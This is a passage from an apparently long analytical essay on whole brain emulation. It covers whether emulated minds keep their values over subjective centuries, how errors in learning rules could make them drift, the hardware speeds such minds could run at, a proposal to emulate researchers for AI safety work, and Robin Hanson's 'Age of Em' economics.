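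Their model combines three processes. Chance events push people in unpredictable directions, people choose and shape surroundings that then affect them, and some influences, such as genes, stay constant. Chance alone would drive the correlation towards zero, but a constant influence keeps pulling people back. In pooled data on neuroticism from ages 1 to 30, the correlations dropped quickly and then seemed to level off at 0.20 to 0.30. According to Damian and colleagues, the model predicted a plateau of about 0.20, before correction for error, for people first tested in adolescence. They found a similar uncorrected correlation of 0.23 after fifty years. This is some evidence for a lasting core, although a correlation still falling towards zero could also be 0.23 at fifty years.

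Other estimates of personality's stable core are higher. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, pooled longitudinal studies and attributed 83 per cent of the reliable differences between people's traits to stable influences. *Open SOEP* (2019), a blog post on a German panel, reports their model's figure as about 70 per cent. For self-esteem, life satisfaction and mood, Anusic and Schimmack estimated the stable share at only about half. An emulation's circumstances might therefore affect her contentment much more than they affect her temperament.

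Without such a core, even very high yearly stability would not preserve traits over centuries. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) compares an older estimate, that traits correlate 0.98 from one year to the next, with newer data implying more than 0.99. If changes compound, a yearly correlation of 0.98 falls to 0.13 after a century, and one of 0.99 falls to 0.37. After a thousand years, both are practically zero. According to the same post, if some influences never change, the correlation will stop falling at whatever level they support.

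Human lives are too short to tell these possibilities apart. Suppose the lasting core is real but small, with s = 0.2 and f = 0.875. The correlation after ten years is again 0.90, and after fifty years it is 0.61, compared with 0.59 if there is no core. A slightly wrong correction for measurement error could hide that difference. "Stable" in these studies also means only that an influence didn't visibly change during the study. An influence that loses half its strength every three hundred years would look permanent in a thirty-year study, because it would keep 93 per cent of its strength over that time, but after a thousand years it would have only about 10 per cent left.

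It's also unclear whether an emulation would have the same constants as a person. The software would presumably hold many properties of its neurons fixed, and these might keep its temperament at least as stable as genes keep a person's. But people may also stay the same because they keep the same body, country, family and line of work, and an emulation could lose or replace all of these several times over. Researchers could measure the curve directly by running several hundred different emulations at k = 1,000 for a few weeks, but they would have to create the minds whose values were in doubt.

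### Whether minds wear out

Both curves hold only if the emulation's mind keeps working. Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads, like other software, might reach capacity limits. After a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, they might go crazy "in some now unknown way" or become less and less able to learn. He gave no evidence for these figures. If such a limit existed, he thought, training might be worth investing in only for backups saved below some critical subjective age.

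In *The Age of Em*, Hanson went further and expected minds to lose flexibility with experience. Large software systems become harder to modify as programmers adapt them to particular uses, because each change has to fit with all the earlier ones. Hanson thinks a mind adapted to one long life would become less flexible in much the same way, even on hardware that never deteriorates, so he expects old emulations to retire.

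Research on people can't easily test that idea, because human brains deteriorate as people gain experience. The ability to reason through unfamiliar problems and respond quickly starts to decline in early or middle adulthood, though vocabulary and general knowledge usually remain stable or grow into a person's sixties. The brain also shrinks, the fibres connecting its regions deteriorate, blood vessels narrow, and many people develop the early changes of Alzheimer's disease. An emulation could omit this physical decay, since the software has to reproduce how neurons signal and learn but not how they decay. It would still inherit any damage present when the donor's brain was scanned.

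Learning may cause some of the decline by itself. In 2014 the language researcher Michael Ramscar and his colleagues argued from computer simulations that older adults are slower to find words partly because they know more words and have more to search through. An emulation could avoid this slowing only by giving up the knowledge. Researchers dispute how much of ordinary ageing this explains, and it is probably not the main reason people get worse at reasoning about new problems. An emulation might keep a forty-year-old's flexibility for centuries if decaying tissue causes most of the loss, but it would become inflexible on any hardware if accumulated learning does.

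Storage could also be a limit, because a faithful emulation has about as many synapses as its donor. New memories must at some point crowd out old ones, as they already seem to do in people. After a thousand years, she might remember very little of the donor's forty years. Some values would probably survive, since someone can stay honest without remembering who taught her to be. Attachments to particular people look more vulnerable. If she no longer remembered growing up with her sister, it's hard to say in what sense she would still love her. Engineers could enlarge her memory, but she would then no longer be the unaltered emulation considered here.

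A loss of flexibility might protect her values, because a mind that can hardly learn is also hard to convert. Whether people actually become less flexible with age is uncertain. Roberts and DelVecchio found that rank-order stability rises up to the age of 50, which fits the idea fairly well. The newer meta-analysis found little rise after 25, which fits it badly, though neither measured the ability to learn. An inflexible emulation would also have problems. Suppose she had promised never to interfere with human property, and after three centuries could no longer understand how people owned things. She might constantly break the promise while caring about it as much as ever.

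### Forty generations a year

If she lived in a town of ten thousand emulations, the others would change too. At 25 years to a generation, a town running at k = 1,000 experiences forty generations' worth of time in each calendar year. Forty generations before 2026, King Cnut ruled England, slavery was legal, and a court might settle a man's guilt by making him carry a red-hot iron. Someone who negotiated a treaty with the town in January would, by December, be dealing with a community as distant in time from the signing as the modern English are from Cnut's subjects.

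The likely change may be smaller than the comparison suggests. Human cultures change partly because old people die and young people who grew up in different conditions replace them. In the fast town nobody has to die, and there may be no young people, since Hanson thought early upload technology would probably not be able to model a child's developing brain. The founders could still be there after a thousand years, and some might remember signing the treaty. The town's values would change only if these same people changed their minds, which people do more slowly than generations replace each other.

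But people who live together change together. If ten thousand emulations each moved one standard deviation, independently and in random directions, most of the movements would cancel out and the town's average would typically shift by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. If shared influences accounted for a tenth of the variance in those movements, the average would typically shift by about a third of a standard deviation, thirty times as much. A religious revival, a famous trial or a fashion for ridiculing soft-hearted people would be such an influence. Residents might also keep roughly the same rank relative to one another, so they would have no nearby example of how people used to be.

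In recent essays, Hanson argues that something similar is already happening to humans, which he calls "cultural drift". In the past, he says, the world had many small cultures, and famine, disease and war eliminated those whose norms worked badly. Since then, trade, travel and mass media have merged them into a few very large ones, while peace and wealth allow a culture to keep harmful norms for a long time. Norms also change faster now. He therefore expects them to drift away from whatever would keep the culture going, and he regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign of this.

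A fast town with no competitors would meet Hanson's conditions for harmful drift almost perfectly, because it is a single culture with a thousand years to change and nothing outside to correct it. But his test is whether a culture can sustain itself, not whether others can live with it. If the town lost interest in making new emulations and played chess for eight centuries, it would have drifted harmfully in his sense without endangering anyone. A town that came to admire conquest might sustain itself very well while being a danger to others.

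Many people would also object to calling such changes drift. The English had reasons for abandoning slavery and trial by ordeal, and few people today would want the values of 1026 back. On this view, a community that argued about ethics for a thousand years might correct mistakes that humans haven't noticed yet, and preserving its original values would mean preserving the mistakes. But people judge the past by the values they have now, so a culture that had drifted at random would also see its history as steady progress toward the truth.

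Saved states would allow better tests than a culture's opinion of itself. Someone could explain the town's reasons to a copy started from a resident's original snapshot and see whether it agreed. Agreement would be some evidence that the reasons were good, but only weak evidence if the person explaining had a thousand years of practice at persuasion. A stronger test would be to start several towns from the same snapshots and keep them apart. If their values changed by drift, the towns should end up with different values, whereas good reasons should lead them towards similar ones. But the towns could also agree because their founders all shared a bias.

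Even if the towns converged on something true, humans might find it hard to live with. For example, the towns might all conclude that the suffering of farm animals matters as much as human suffering, and that nobody may stand by while it continues. They could be right and still come into conflict with most people now alive.

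## Emulations with imperfect models of learning, and the speeds hardware allows

The emulations considered so far ran on an error-free brain model. The first real ones almost certainly won't, and neuroscientists know least about the rules by which a brain changes with experience, which are the part of the model that matters most over a long life. Present computers also could not run an emulation at anywhere near k = 1,000.

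### Firing and learning

Suppose an old friend telephones the emulation and lets slip that he once lied to her. Which of her neurons respond in the next second depends on how neurons fire. Whether she trusts him less a year later depends on how the call changes her synapses. The update rule F therefore has two parts. Let a stand for the activity of the neurons, w for the strengths of the synapses, u for the input and c for the chemical conditions, such as dopamine and stress hormones. Then

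a(n+1) = A(a(n), w(n), u(n)) and w(n+1) = w(n) + L(a(n), w(n), c(n)).

A is the firing rule and L is the learning rule. L changes almost nothing in a single step, but over decades it strongly influences what the emulation remembers, fears and enjoys.

| Process | Time it takes in a brain | Clock time at k = 1,000 | Large simulations today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire | Milliseconds | Microseconds | Included |
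| Synapses briefly tire or strengthen | Up to a few seconds | Up to a few milliseconds | Sometimes included |
| Synapses change lastingly | Minutes to hours | Up to tens of seconds | Mostly left out |
| Synapses grow and disappear | Days to weeks | Minutes to half an hour | Mostly left out |

Modellers have learning rules to choose from. One common rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it if they fire in the opposite order. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the simple version of this rule fails to reproduce the effects of bursts and of firing frequency. An even simpler rule, which strengthens a synapse whenever both neurons are active at the same time, needs extra terms to stop the synapse from growing without limit.

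It's hard to find out which learning rule a living brain follows. An electrode can record a neuron firing within milliseconds, but to observe learning, a researcher would have to follow the same synapses for hours or days in a working brain. The microscopes that show synapses in enough detail require dead tissue. Experimenters therefore study learning in brain slices and cultured cells, often with artificial patterns of stimulation, and nobody knows how well the results apply to a person in everyday life. A donor's brain can also be scanned only once, so if engineers later discover that learning depends on a protein they didn't measure, they can't go back and measure it.

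Most simulations avoid the problem by keeping w fixed. Zanichelli and colleagues base their estimates of computing needs on two such models and acknowledge that neither could form new memories. A human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Its values could not drift however long it ran, but it also could not learn anything new, such as a colleague's name.

### Worms, flies and mice

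The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986. The most advanced model of the whole animal is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail and a body with 96 muscles, and it crawls towards a chemical attractant in a realistic zigzag. Its developers adjusted the strengths of the synapses, which they had not measured, until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The strengths then stay fixed, and unlike a living worm, the model cannot learn to seek out smells that come with food.

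Even for the worm, a wiring diagram leaves out a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that tested how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small proteins that can alter a circuit's behaviour for seconds to hours, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

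The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 model that uses the fly's complete wiring. When researchers fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the network and activated the feeding neurons, much as in real flies. But the researchers had silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering, and the model does not fly, court or learn. For the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, Schons reports models only of parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons in one column of the visual cortex.

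In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). They guessed at the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, because MRI is far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of biological speed, so the roughly five minutes of brain activity it simulated would have taken about ten hours to run. The simulation showed that a computer can handle that many neurons, but it did not reproduce a person's mind.

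Researchers don't agree on whether an emulation has to learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, web edition) lists minimum requirements for neuron count, wiring, cell types and timing, but not for learning. Schons argues in his own essay that any viable emulation must include changes in wiring caused by activity, as well as hormones and similar influences. No existing model of any animal meets his requirements.

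### Why errors in learning threaten values

If the firing rule is badly wrong, the operators will probably notice at once, because the emulation will have seizures, talk nonsense or fail to wake up. If the learning rule is slightly wrong, the emulation will wake up as the donor, recognise her sister and pass every test the operators give her that day. The fault will appear only later, as she learns from new experiences.

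Suppose the learning rule strengthens the synapses involved in fear by 0.01 per cent too much each subjective day. Nobody could detect that in a day, because it is far smaller than the ordinary variation in a brain. After a year, those synapses are 3.7 per cent too strong, and after ten years 44 per cent. By then the emulated person might be suspicious and avoid strangers, and would have memories of real slights to explain why. Random daily errors of the same size would be much less dangerous, because they would mostly cancel and typically add up to only about 0.6 per cent in ten years. Real brains also have processes that keep synapses within bounds, which might stop the growth much sooner. But these processes are slow and poorly understood, and the modellers would have to model them correctly.

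Drugs and sleep loss give some idea of what a partly wrong brain model might be like. Some antidepressants alter how people respond to emotional events, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) interfere with forming new memories, and a week of bad sleep can make someone irritable and reckless. All of these people can still hold a conversation and say who they are. Patients can lose a surprising amount of brain tissue to injury or surgery and remain recognisably themselves, so small chemical changes throughout the brain can apparently alter someone's character more than a large local loss does.

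The comparison with drugged or sleep-deprived people is only partly about learning. A sleepless person is irritable because her neurons are firing differently that day. The evidence shows that a brain with abnormal chemistry can still produce a coherent person, so coherence is a poor test of whether an emulation is accurate. It doesn't show that errors in learning are the main way this happens. A drug wears off and a tired person can sleep, but a faulty learning rule keeps altering the synapses for as long as the emulation runs, and correcting the rule later would not restore their earlier strengths.

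Engineers would probably use much the same learning rules for every emulation, since people seem to differ more in their wiring than in how their synapses work. An error in a shared rule would therefore push a whole town of emulations in the same direction, leaving no unaffected neighbours for comparison. Even towns kept apart to test for drift would change in the same way, and an observer might take their agreement as evidence that they had discovered something true.

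### The same fault at a higher speed

Speed does not make an error in the learning rule larger per subjective year, but it brings the consequences sooner. At k = 1,000, a fault that takes a subjective decade to show appears after 3.65 days of real time. Operators who check on the emulation once a week might find her changed beyond repair without having seen any intermediate stages.

The same speed would help the operators test her. Before trusting her with anything important, they could run a trial copy for four days at k = 1,000 to see how the next ten years might change her. At human speed the test would take ten years, and few companies or governments would wait. An emulation running at k = 1,000 could therefore be better tested than one running at k = 1, provided that the operators finish the test before they give the fast one any power. The trial is morally troubling, since the copy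 may be a person who spends ten years going mad.

A trial run can only reveal faults that somebody recognises. Psychosis would be obvious, but a gradual loss of interest in other people would be much harder to judge, because ordinary people also change over ten years. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so researchers could not compare the emulation with its living donor. They could instead check the learning rules on mice, by comparing emulated mice with living ones from the same starting point. An emulated mouse at k = 1,000 would live through two years in under eighteen hours, but at least the first comparison would still take two years, because the living mice would age at the normal rate.

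Existing tests of brain models cover far shorter periods. Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench as one of the field's most advanced benchmarks. It gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and scores its predictions for the next thirty seconds. A model with no learning rule could score perfectly on it.

### How fast a computer could run one

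Simulations commonly update a brain model every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. The faster the emulation runs, the less real time the computer has for each update.

| Speedup factor k | Clock time per update | Distance light travels in that time | Calendar time for 1,000 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km | 1,000 years |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km | 200 years |
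| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 30 m | 1 year |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | 8.8 hours |

A rough estimate posted on an online forum in 2026 is that emulating one human would require 10,000 to 40,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. The central figure is 20,000, with a top speed of about five times human speed. At two dollars per processor per hour, 20,000 processors would cost $40,000 an hour.

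Memory largely determines the number of processors. The web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' report gives 1 to 3 petabytes for a human-scale model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take between 12,500 and 37,500 H100s, close to the forum estimate. But that model has no lasting learning. The forum estimate adds memory for learning, then reduces the total by storing numbers less precisely and, in its central and low cases, by deleting many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a brain model can lose those synapses and still behave like the same person. Schons also mentions 20,000 GPUs, but for the simplest possible neurons, so the matching figures don't confirm each other.

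An emulation can run only as fast as its processors can update their neurons and exchange signals. With 20,000 processors, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds per update, which leaves some time for synapses and for exchanging signals with other processors. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds and can't finish. More processors would help, at a higher cost, because each would have fewer neurons to update. But at a hundred times human speed, each update must finish in about the time a message takes to cross the computer's network and return, so adding more of today's processors would no longer help.

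These figures are probably optimistic for today's hardware. They assume that the computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, rather than ten thousand times a second. Without that saving, the estimate rises to several hundred thousand processors or more, even at human speed. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that this "event-driven" approach could cut the computing load enormously, but they warn that the benefit may shrink in large, dense networks and that most current software doesn't support it well. An emulation at five times human speed would also have to run 600 times faster than the Fudan simulation did, with more complicated neurons and many more synapses. And if a faithful emulation needs much finer biological detail, all these numbers are far too low. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power required varied by a factor of 10¹⁵, depending on the level of detail.

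None of this is a law of physics. In a real brain, a signal can take several milliseconds to get from one region to another. At k = 1,000, a delay of ten milliseconds becomes ten microseconds, and light travels 3 kilometres in that time. Distant parts of the computer therefore don't have to exchange signals at every update, as long as engineers place closely connected neurons physically close together.

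Hanson's much higher estimate relies on differences of this kind. In *The Age of Em*, he expects the cost of running an emulation to stay roughly proportional to its speed up to about a million times human speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 120 metres per second, while electronic circuits carry them at perhaps half the speed of light, over a million times faster. A brain-sized machine with a separate circuit for each part could in principle run about that many times faster than a brain before signal delays became the limit. This argument is about what mature technology might permit, and it assumes that somebody can build, power and cool such a machine.

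BrainScaleS, a family of experimental chips from Heidelberg University, shows that the principle works on a small scale. Each artificial neuron is a circuit whose voltage physically rises and falls as a biological neuron's does, rather than being calculated step by step. The circuits run much faster than neurons because their components are so small. The first generation ran about 10,000 times faster than biology, and the second runs about 1,000 times faster. The newer chips can also apply learning rules as they run, so an experimenter can watch a day of learning in a minute and a half.

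A second-generation chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, so matching it would take 1.3 billion chips, and connecting them would be harder than making them. Manufacturing also makes the circuits vary slightly, and each synapse has only 64 levels of strength. These imperfections are acceptable for many experiments, but they would be another possible source of small, consistent errors in an emulation meant to keep the donor's character for centuries.

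So k = 1,000 is physically plausible, but no known way exists to reach it for a human brain with 2026 computers. At five times human speed, the 1,000 subjective years in the earlier cases would take 200 years and cost about $70 billion at current prices.

### Emulating trusted researchers

David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, has argued for an "uploading moonshot", a crash programme to emulate human researchers so that they can work on AI safety at high speed. The proposal depends on how soon emulations arrive and how fast they run. He presented his ideas at a workshop near Oxford in May 2023. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a way to create software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". It says the strategy works only if powerful AI is not about to arrive, a concerted effort can greatly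 speed up the development of emulation, and hurrying doesn't create new dangers.

At k = 1,000, ten good researchers would do ten thousand years of work in a calendar year. At k = 5 they would do fifty, at about $70 million per researcher-year. By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run about fifty emulations at k = 5, which would do as much work as 250 ordinary people. A government that wanted more safety research could hire that many people for a tiny fraction of the price.

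Supporters could answer that hardware will improve, or that engineers could train a smaller program that needs less computation to imitate an emulation. The second idea gives up much of what made the plan attractive, because the imitation would not be guaranteed to reach the donor's conclusions in situations outside its training. To check how its opinions develop over ten years, somebody would have to run the full emulation for ten years as well.

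Timing is a more basic difficulty. Schons and the Allen Institute both expect a human emulation to take a few decades, and many AI researchers expect AI that can match human researchers well before then. At the 2023 workshop, however, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested that uploading a human might be possible within five years, and that a scan could take one year and cost less than $100 million. Three years later, nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain. Schons writes that he first took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but that the speed of AI development has since made him less certain that emulation would help.

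Powerful AI could speed up work on emulation by tracing neurons in brain images and designing better experiments, but it couldn't make cells develop faster. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, preparing a brain for scanning takes weeks, and a careful team would want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain. Even with the AI's help, an emulation would probably arrive at least six months after the AI, and more likely over a year, and by then the emulated researchers might have little to add.

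Some critics also worry that emulation research would hasten powerful AI. Long before anyone emulated a whole person, laboratories would have detailed data from parts of many brains, and AI developers could train systems on it. One rough calculation suggests that $100 million spent on emulation would advance AI by only about a day. But the calculation relies on guesses about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI, and past contributions may not predict what developers could do with a new kind of data.

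The plan is most promising if governments agree to halt AI development. Emulations might then be ready in time and have no cheaper rival. But a halt of several decades would also give ordinary researchers that long to think. Fast researchers would be most useful if the halt were likely to collapse soon after they arrived, which is a narrow window to plan for.

If the emulations did arrive in time, people would still have to decide whether to trust them. Scanning would kill the volunteer's body, and critics argue that anyone who agreed to it would be unusual and perhaps a fanatic. Others reply that people have always joined dangerous expeditions for good reasons, and that someone already dying of cancer would have little to lose. So there would probably be volunteers, but it's less clear that enough would come from the few people who are both outstanding at this research and widely trusted.

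Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy. People earn trust while they have families, colleagues and laws around them and can't do much damage alone. An emulated researcher would be software owned or guarded by an institution, working alongside copies of herself, possibly on a task that could decide the world's future. Nobody's past conduct shows how they would behave in that situation. Defenders of the plan can reply that the same is true of any new AI system, and that an emulation at least begins with human feelings and a known history. But developers can train an AI system for the job from the start, and may find its internal workings easier to study than a copied brain. Neither side has test results to support its case, because no emulation exists.

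The donor's history is most informative about the first few subjective years, before the effects of experience and learning errors have had much time to accumulate. Operators might therefore let each copy work for only a year or two and then have her pass her notes to a fresh copy. This would contain the drift, but each new copy would have to learn what the earlier ones had discovered, and on a project that needed a century of thought, later copies might spend most of their time reading notes.

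## Hanson's economy of copied workers

Robin Hanson also expects employers to start fresh copies of a worker and stop them soon afterwards, but to save money rather than to preserve the worker's values. His scenario adds competition, which the earlier cases left out, and competition leads to selection among copies.

Hanson made the basic argument in *If Uploads Come First* and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em*. Both assume that emulations, or "ems", become cheap before artificial intelligence can replace human labour. Many AI researchers now expect the reverse. If they are right, there might be little demand for copied workers and much less of the competition that drives Hanson's scenario.

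### How copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The original would keep her paintings, spouse and job, and the copy would start from scratch. The lawyer may well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer and body instead of relying on a gift, and repay the loan from its wages.

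Each copy can then make the same decision. The number of lawyers grows until their pay falls to nearly the lowest amount that any one capable lawyer will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, even though more lawyers are working than ever before, a large share of them copies of one person. The argument holds even if only a few ems want copies, provided there are still too many of them to conspire to keep wages high.

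Suppose an em costs h to run for a subjective year, needs at least c in extra income to find that life acceptable, and does q units of work in that year. The em will keep making copies as long as the price of a unit of work is above (h + c)/q, so competition pushes the price down to the lowest value of (h + c)/q among the ems who can do the job. For example, let h be $1. Ann drafts 100 contracts a year and wants $4 extra, so she needs 5 cents a contract. Ben drafts only 80 but wants just $1 extra, so he needs 2.5 cents a contract, and his copies take over the market. To win it back, Ann would have to draft more than 200 contracts a year or accept less extra income.

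In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates how many donors this would take. Once 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. He calls all the copies of one original human a "clan", and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. The original humans behind those clans would be one in eight million of the people now alive, and Hanson compares them to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

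"Spurs" would do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. Many spur tasks would take about a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds at k = 1,000. Spurs cost less to run than ordinary ems because they don't need evenings and nights off. If an ordinary em works twelve hours of each subjective day, half of its running cost goes on rest, and Hanson puts the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three. Whatever a spur learns is usually lost with it. But a mind that runs for an hour has no time for its values to drift, so most of the minds at work at any moment would have values very close to those of the longer-lived ems they came from.

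An em that keeps running becomes less flexible than its younger rivals after a few subjective centuries and retires, usually to a slower speed. Because running cost is roughly proportional to speed, a retiree at human speed costs about a thousandth as much per day as a worker at k = 1,000. A subjective year costs about the same at either speed, so slow retirement is cheap only because the retiree experiences less time. Hanson roughly estimates that the em era will last a year or two of calendar time. If it ended in upheaval after two years, an em that had retired to human speed at the start would have had two subjective years of retirement.

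### Why most ems would run a thousand times faster

Hanson expects a typical em to run at about k = 1,000, far below the highest speed he thinks affordable, even though an hour of thought costs about the same at any speed and employers would get it sooner from a faster em. Ems running at the typical speed or slower can meet in virtual reality from anywhere in a city, while faster ones have to live closer together. But if ems run too slowly, the economy changes before they finish their careers.

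Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month. The economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, quotes Hanson's reasoning in a critical review on Econlib. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times longer, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. Hanson also notes that growth sped up greatly when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

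| Speedup factor k | Subjective time per doubling | Size of economy after one subjective year | Doublings in a 50-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 4,096 times larger | 600 |
| 10 | 10 months | 2.3 times larger | 60 |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 9% larger | 6 |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 0.8% larger | 0.6 |

An em at k = 10 would experience an economy that doubled every ten subjective months, and much of what it learned in training would soon be useless. At k = 1,000, a whole career would fit between two doublings. Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the main reason for such speeds is that ems could keep using their early training for a subjective century or more. To them, the economy would seem to grow much more slowly than today's world economy does. New technology would therefore put less pressure on a fast em's habits in any one subjective year than it puts on people's habits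 now. But the ten months in which a human sees ten doublings would last at least ten subjective centuries for these ems, and Hanson calls that plenty of time for cultural and social change.

Hanson expects ems to cluster at a few speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. A one-minute remark therefore lasts eight minutes for a listener one level up, and over an hour for a listener two levels up. Either em can match the other's speed for a while, but the slower one has to pay to speed up. Cities may therefore separate into districts by speed, and visiting another speed's culture may become a form of exotic travel.

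These clusters also form social classes. Managers and programmers run fast, and speed comes with other marks of high status. The classes would share less and less history, because ems at k = 1,000 live through 83 years in a calendar month, while those one level down live through ten. Voting rules could widen the gap. Hanson thinks that giving each em one vote would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible, though only with intrusive monitoring. If humans voted in the same speed-weighted system, eight million ems at k = 1,000 would have as much weight as all eight billion people.

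### Hanson's 1994 account of how values evolve

Hanson starts from the view that natural selection gave humans desires such as comfort, friendship and adventure because those desires helped our ancestors multiply. Given enough generations in a new environment, selection should reshape these desires to suit it. This process is very slow in humans, and the world now changes much faster than inherited values can. Hanson regards falling populations in Europe as a temporary mismatch between inherited values and the new environment.

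A human parent needs about twenty years to raise a child, who may reject the parent's values. An em can be copied at once as an adult, and the copy starts with exactly the same values, so outside ideas have less chance to interfere. The em population can grow as fast as people can arrange loans, build hardware, learn new jobs and find work for the new copies.

Hanson argues that the em population stops growing when ems no longer want to copy themselves at the going wage, or when they could not cover their expenses on a lower one. If everyone's values stayed typical, the population would reach the first limit early, because few people today who would make productive ems would agree to work for subsistence wages. But the few who would agree, capable people who "value life even when life is hard", keep copying themselves after everyone else has stopped. Their values soon dominate the population,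 and values can then change only as fast as individuals drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

Investors would speed up the process. When choosing which ems to lend to, they would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people are the most likely to repay. Investors could also try drugs or even torture on copies, restarting from the same saved state whenever an experiment failed. Hanson does not advocate this, but he expects somebody would do it if it worked. He suspects it would be unnecessary, because ordinary human values already vary enough to meet the demand. He also thinks members of a family of a million copies would try hard to differ from each other, as he believes twins do when they grow up together, which would give selection still more variety to act on.

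Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour the values that bring a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments. Ems too shy to make copies would lose ground, as would ems that make them recklessly because they like having them around, though the reckless ems' numbers would rise at first. Because leisure and training can pay for themselves, ems would not become as poor as possible, but they would give up "frills", meaning pleasures that don't make them more productive in the long run.

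Attitudes to death change for the same reason. Suppose making a copy has a small chance of a large profit, but the copy will most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. An em who regards that as death will decline. Another may regard it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because only the experiences since the last copying are lost. Hanson expects the second kind of em to spread.

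In a footnote, Hanson also predicts that ems will care roughly about the logarithm of their returns over short, independent periods. The logarithm matters because gains and losses multiply. Suppose a lineage bets everything it owns each month on an even chance of tripling its money or losing it all. The average result of each bet is a 50 per cent gain, but after ten months the lineage has only one chance in 1,024 of having any money left. If its thousand members instead bet their own shares separately, about half win and the lineage's wealth rises by roughly 50 per cent. Selection might therefore produce ems who are careful with the whole lineage's fortune and casual about their own existence.

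Hanson thinks the desire to have children would be among the hardest to change because it is so deep-seated. But early technology probably could not model a growing brain, and later a child would still be a poor investment compared with another trained adult. Many ems might keep wanting children but almost never be able to have them.

The choice of donors, the fastest part of this process, picks out values that some people already hold and copies them a million times, without changing anybody. Each em could match its donor perfectly and lie well within the human range, even though the population as a whole was quite unlike humanity. The same selection would happen even at k = 1, but at k = 1,000 investors need only a calendar month to find out who has worked hard and repaid their loans over 83 subjective years.

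### What ems would care about

*The Age of Em* turns this general argument into predictions about particular parts of life. Hanson often gives several reasons for a prediction, so the last column of the table is partly interpretation.

| Part of life | What Hanson expects | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day | Choice of donors, selection among copies |
| Leisure | Less of it, in spectacular virtual surroundings | Selection among copies |
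| Religion and ritual | A reversal of the recent decline | Choice of donors, culture |
| Social order | More regard for honour and hierarchy, less for consensus and variety | Culture |
| Death | Little distress at ending a copy after a short task | Selection among copies |
| Copies | More trust within a clan than among today's families or twins | Culture |
| Love | Couples still form, though sex may matter less | Human brain design |
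| Friendship | It lasts, mostly within the work team | Human brain design, culture |

Hanson has separate reasons for expecting ems to be religious. More productive people today tend to be married and religious, he says, so employers who copy the most productive people will get many believers without selecting for religion. He thinks poverty will also make em culture more religious. In his account, strong social pressure turned foragers into farmers who respected religion, rank and hard work. As people in industrial countries grew rich, the pressure eased and they drifted back towards foragers' values, such as leisure, sharing and variety. Ems earn little more than they need to live, so they should become more like farmers again.

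The argument from poverty is weaker than the one from donors. In his review on Econlib, Caplan objects that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, and that richer people and societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that he had cited strong correlations between nations' wealth and their culture, and had explained which kind of conservatism he meant. But an em's poverty would be very different from a farmer's. Hanson says that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or sudden death, the hardships that may have made farmers turn to religion and authority.

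Hanson bases his predictions about love and friendship on what ems inherit from their donors. Ems don't need sex to reproduce, so some might suppress the desire, but Hanson expects them still to want romance and lasting partners. If employers want more of one sex than the other, the partners in some couples might run at different speeds, so one would age faster than the other. In large labour markets, employers would copy whole teams, whose members would start and finish together and mostly socialise with one another. An em might therefore have its closest friends around for its whole life, which few humans do.

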